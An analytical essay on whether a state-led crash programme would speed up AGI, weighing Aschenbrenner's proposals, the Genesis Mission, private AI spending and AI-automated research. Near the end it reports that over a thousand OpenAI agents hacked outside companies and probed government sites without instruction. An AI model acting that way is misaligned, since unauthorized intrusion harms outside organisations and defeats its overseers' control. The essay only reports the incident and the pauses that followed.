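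| Production function | Researchers can estimate how much performance they get for more computing power, data or training time | Good for predicting text, poor for doing a job |
| Capital intensity | Progress depends more on things money can buy than on rare talent | Fairly strong |
| Parallel approaches | There are several possible ways round each obstacle | Mixed: many laboratories, but most build on language models |
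| Fast feedback | Tests quickly show whether an approach works | Strong in mathematics and coding, weak for long jobs |
| Behaviour of insiders | Well-informed companies or governments suddenly spend far more | Strong for companies, weak for governments |

The list of sub-problems probably matters most, because a field could do well on everything else and still lack an essential idea.

Insiders' behaviour has changed the most. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets of more than $10 billion. Levin and Maas took this as a fairly strong signal that insiders didn't think AGI was close. By the same reasoning, today's enormous spending suggests that insiders expect more money to produce progress. But companies can also profit from AI that falls well short of AGI, so they may be spending only because they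 expect more customers.

Insiders can be wrong, too. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year pursuing roughly what people now call AGI. Levin and Maas think the agency misjudged how close AGI was. They add that even if nine out of ten such government programmes are premature, the tenth makes the possibility worth taking seriously. Governments that fund the premature programmes may disagree.

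Officials might not wait for good evidence that a big enough programme could reach AGI. If they think it could, they will expect a rival's officials to think so too, and they may start early for fear of coming second.

### Proposals for a state-led project

In *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compares this with early 2020, when almost nobody took Covid-19 seriously, yet within a few weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

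Most of his reasons concern control rather than speed. He doubts that start-ups can protect their models from Chinese spies, and he doesn't want individual chief executives to command what he expects to be the world's most powerful weapon. Because he doesn't think a principle is missing, he doesn't need to argue that a government could find one. If one is missing, the project could spend its trillions and still fall short.

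The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* puts a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among its recommendations. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted for the report. It proposes funding and multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the project, the highest priority under US defence procurement rules, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders first. These measures would be very useful if researchers already knew what to build, but they aren't aimed at finding a different method.

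Officials now often compare the AI race to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), who criticizes nuclear analogies for AI in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that US energy secretary Chris Wright called the race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to an actual programme of this kind. It began with an executive order of 24 November 2025 (Department of Energy, 2026), and the White House likened it to the Manhattan Project. But Genesis mainly aims to use AI in science rather than to reach AGI. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* explains that the department wants to build AI into its own research and operations, as part of an effort to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

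The department has made modest progress. In July 2026, after several delays, it showed a recorded demonstration of the software platform that researchers will share, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). It also announced 278 awards to research teams, the largest being $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. By October, the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies contributing tools and computing credits.

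Public money has been harder to get. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the programme, but that its director, Darío Gil, considered it "limited by funding". Both chambers of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion budget request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee proposed about $468 million for work related to Genesis. At its peak, the Manhattan Project used about 0.4% of GDP. The same share today would be around $128 billion a year, over 270 times the Senate committee's figure.

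Gil and the directors of the national laboratories also declined to define success by a single ambitious goal, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. That may suit a ten-year effort in fields ranging from fusion to biology. But Genesis is poor evidence of what a crash programme for AGI could do, because it lacks a single goal, an urgent deadline and wartime-scale funding.

### What a crash programme could hurry

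More money and political support could certainly speed up the building of AI infrastructure. A government could pay for chip factories and power stations before it was sure of needing them, relax planning rules and give data centres priority for equipment. The risk of waste would be lower than it was for plants that made bomb material, because a data centre can run many different AI methods, while a gaseous diffusion plant could only separate isotopes. This advantage would disappear if AGI needed a very different kind of computer.

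Merging the leading companies' computers would help as well, though perhaps less than one might expect. Suppose four companies have equal amounts of computing power. A merged project would have four times as much as any one of them. At Aschenbrenner's estimate of tenfold growth a year, counting better algorithms, each company would have made the same fourfold gain by itself in:

log 4 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.6 years

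That is about seven months, and the merger can happen only once. To gain more time, the project would have to build computers or improve algorithms faster than the companies would have.

A crash programme could also test known methods sooner. For example, developers have several ideas for making models learn continually, but trying each one on a large model is expensive. A single well-funded project could try more of them at once, and its researchers could stop repeating experiments that rival companies had already run but kept secret. Like other parallel efforts, this would fail if every method lacked the same necessary idea.

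Some features of a government project might make a missing idea harder to find. Aschenbrenner expects such a project to involve extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. Szilard blamed secrecy for keeping American physicists from combining facts they already had in 1940. A project that hired everyone it could to work on scaling might also take people away from companies such as AMI Labs and SSI, which are looking for other approaches.

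### How much time it would save

Suppose that AGI needs only four more years of scale-up, and a crash programme cuts this to two, a saving of 50%. If someone first had to find a missing idea, and this took ten years with or without the programme, the same two years would be a saving of only 14% out of 14 years. Even if the programme made the scale-up instantaneous, it would save only four of the 14 years, or 29%.

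The result also depends on whether money helps to find the idea, and on whether the scale-up has to wait for it.

| Situation | Years without a crisis | Years with a crisis | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea is missing | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| An idea is missing, and extra money doesn't help to find it | 14 | 12 | 14% |
| An idea is missing, and extra money makes the search 1.6 times as fast | 14 | 8.3 | 41% |
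| An idea is missing, but companies finish the scale-up while they wait | 10 | 10 | 0% |

All these numbers are invented. The 1.6 is the speed-up from ten times the staff if λ is 0.2. Adding staff may help much less with finding a missing principle than with ordinary research.

Companies are building data centres without waiting for new AI methods, so the computers a new method needs may already exist when someone thinks of it. If so, a crash programme that only builds data centres faster would save no time. But the method would probably still need some development, which a crash programme could speed up.

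Someone who doesn't know whether an idea is missing should average the years, not the percentages. If the first two rows are equally likely, the expected wait is nine years without a programme and seven with one. The expected saving is therefore two years, or 22%, whereas averaging 50% and 14% would give 32%.

### Is private spending already at crisis scale?

The example assumes that a government can still double the speed of scale-up. Levin and Maas thought a Manhattan-style AGI project would need 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which would put it effectively beyond the means of private companies. That assumption has not aged well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), these four companies alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. If US GDP is about $32 trillion:

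$725 billion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 2.3%

This is between five and six times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The four companies spend some of the money abroad, and some on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Much of the equipment will run existing AI products for customers instead of training new ones. The companies also compete, so they duplicate work that a single project would do once. But even if only a fifth of the money helped develop more advanced AI, that fifth would be about 0.45% of GDP, slightly above the Manhattan Project's share.

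A fifth may be too low. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites an estimate that the leading developers use less than 40% of their computing power to serve users. However, those developers are not the same companies as the four big spenders, and the column doesn't give details of the estimate.

The United States had spent almost nothing on fission when the war began in Europe, so its government could increase the effort thousands of times over. A government can't do that with AI, because the four companies already spend $725 billion a year. Even if it paid to double that, the suppliers of chips and electrical equipment might not be able to meet the extra demand. A crash programme might therefore cut four years of scale-up to three rather than two.

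If private investors lost confidence in AI, a government that saw AGI as an emergency could keep the work going. In *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) contrasts the bomb, a model of state industrial policy, with an AI industry that grew out of search engines and advertising. He writes that technology companies first paid for AI from their own cash, but that it now increasingly depends on Wall Street. If that funding stopped, the government's main contribution might be to prevent a delay, much as military buyers supported semiconductors before there was a large civilian market.

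### Could AI make ideas easier to buy?

None of the earlier emergencies involved a technology that could help invent its own successor. If AI systems can do research, a government could add thousands of researchers by buying chips, so money might also speed up the search for a missing idea. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, thinks upcoming models could automate AI research.

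In September 2026, two companies made more specific claims about their own systems. Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled person would need a few days to complete. People still direct it and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

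Both claims are self-reported. Even if they are accurate, the work that people still do limits the overall gain. Suppose AI did 26% of the research instantly while people did the rest at their old speed:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

AI would have to do 90% of research to make it ten times as fast in this way. This calculation is crude, because AI may not do all the work on a project it leads, and it also helps with projects that people lead.

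The larger question is whether better AI would speed up research enough to keep the process going by itself. The standard equation for research progress gives a condition for this. Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to the level of technology, *A*. Then:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

As before, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If λ is greater than β, each advance makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. Economists have not measured either number well enough to say which will happen. The condition also applies only if people are no longer needed, and the companies themselves say they still are.

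It is also unclear whether AI researchers would find new principles or just test variations on old ones faster. Townhall credits unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic with resolving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. If such results hold up, they are good evidence that AI can find ideas experts have missed. But mathematicians can state a problem exactly and check a proof, while nobody can yet specify what is missing for AGI, if anything is. A thousand copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, which would make them much less useful than a thousand independent researchers.

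This objection is stronger than the one about private spending because, if it is right, the limit that applied to earlier crises might no longer apply. But so far, the evidence mostly shows AI speeding up work that people have already defined.

### Emergencies that slow AI down

An emergency can also lead people to pause. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies without being told to, and over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall. Amodei also called for slower progress. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its newest models (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

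Aschenbrenner had expected alarming incidents, including autonomous hacking, to push Washington towards a government project. The first response was much milder. The companies agreed at the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. He could still be right, since he expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028.

A government takeover wouldn't necessarily aim for speed. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize AI companies because he considers them dangerous. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, quoted in Common Dreams, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

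How much a crash programme would speed up AGI, and how much a pause would delay it, both depend on whether AGI needs a new idea or only larger training runs. If it needs only larger runs, stopping all of them for a year delays AGI by about a year. If it needs a new idea, and researchers can keep looking for it with smaller models, the same pause may cause very little delay.
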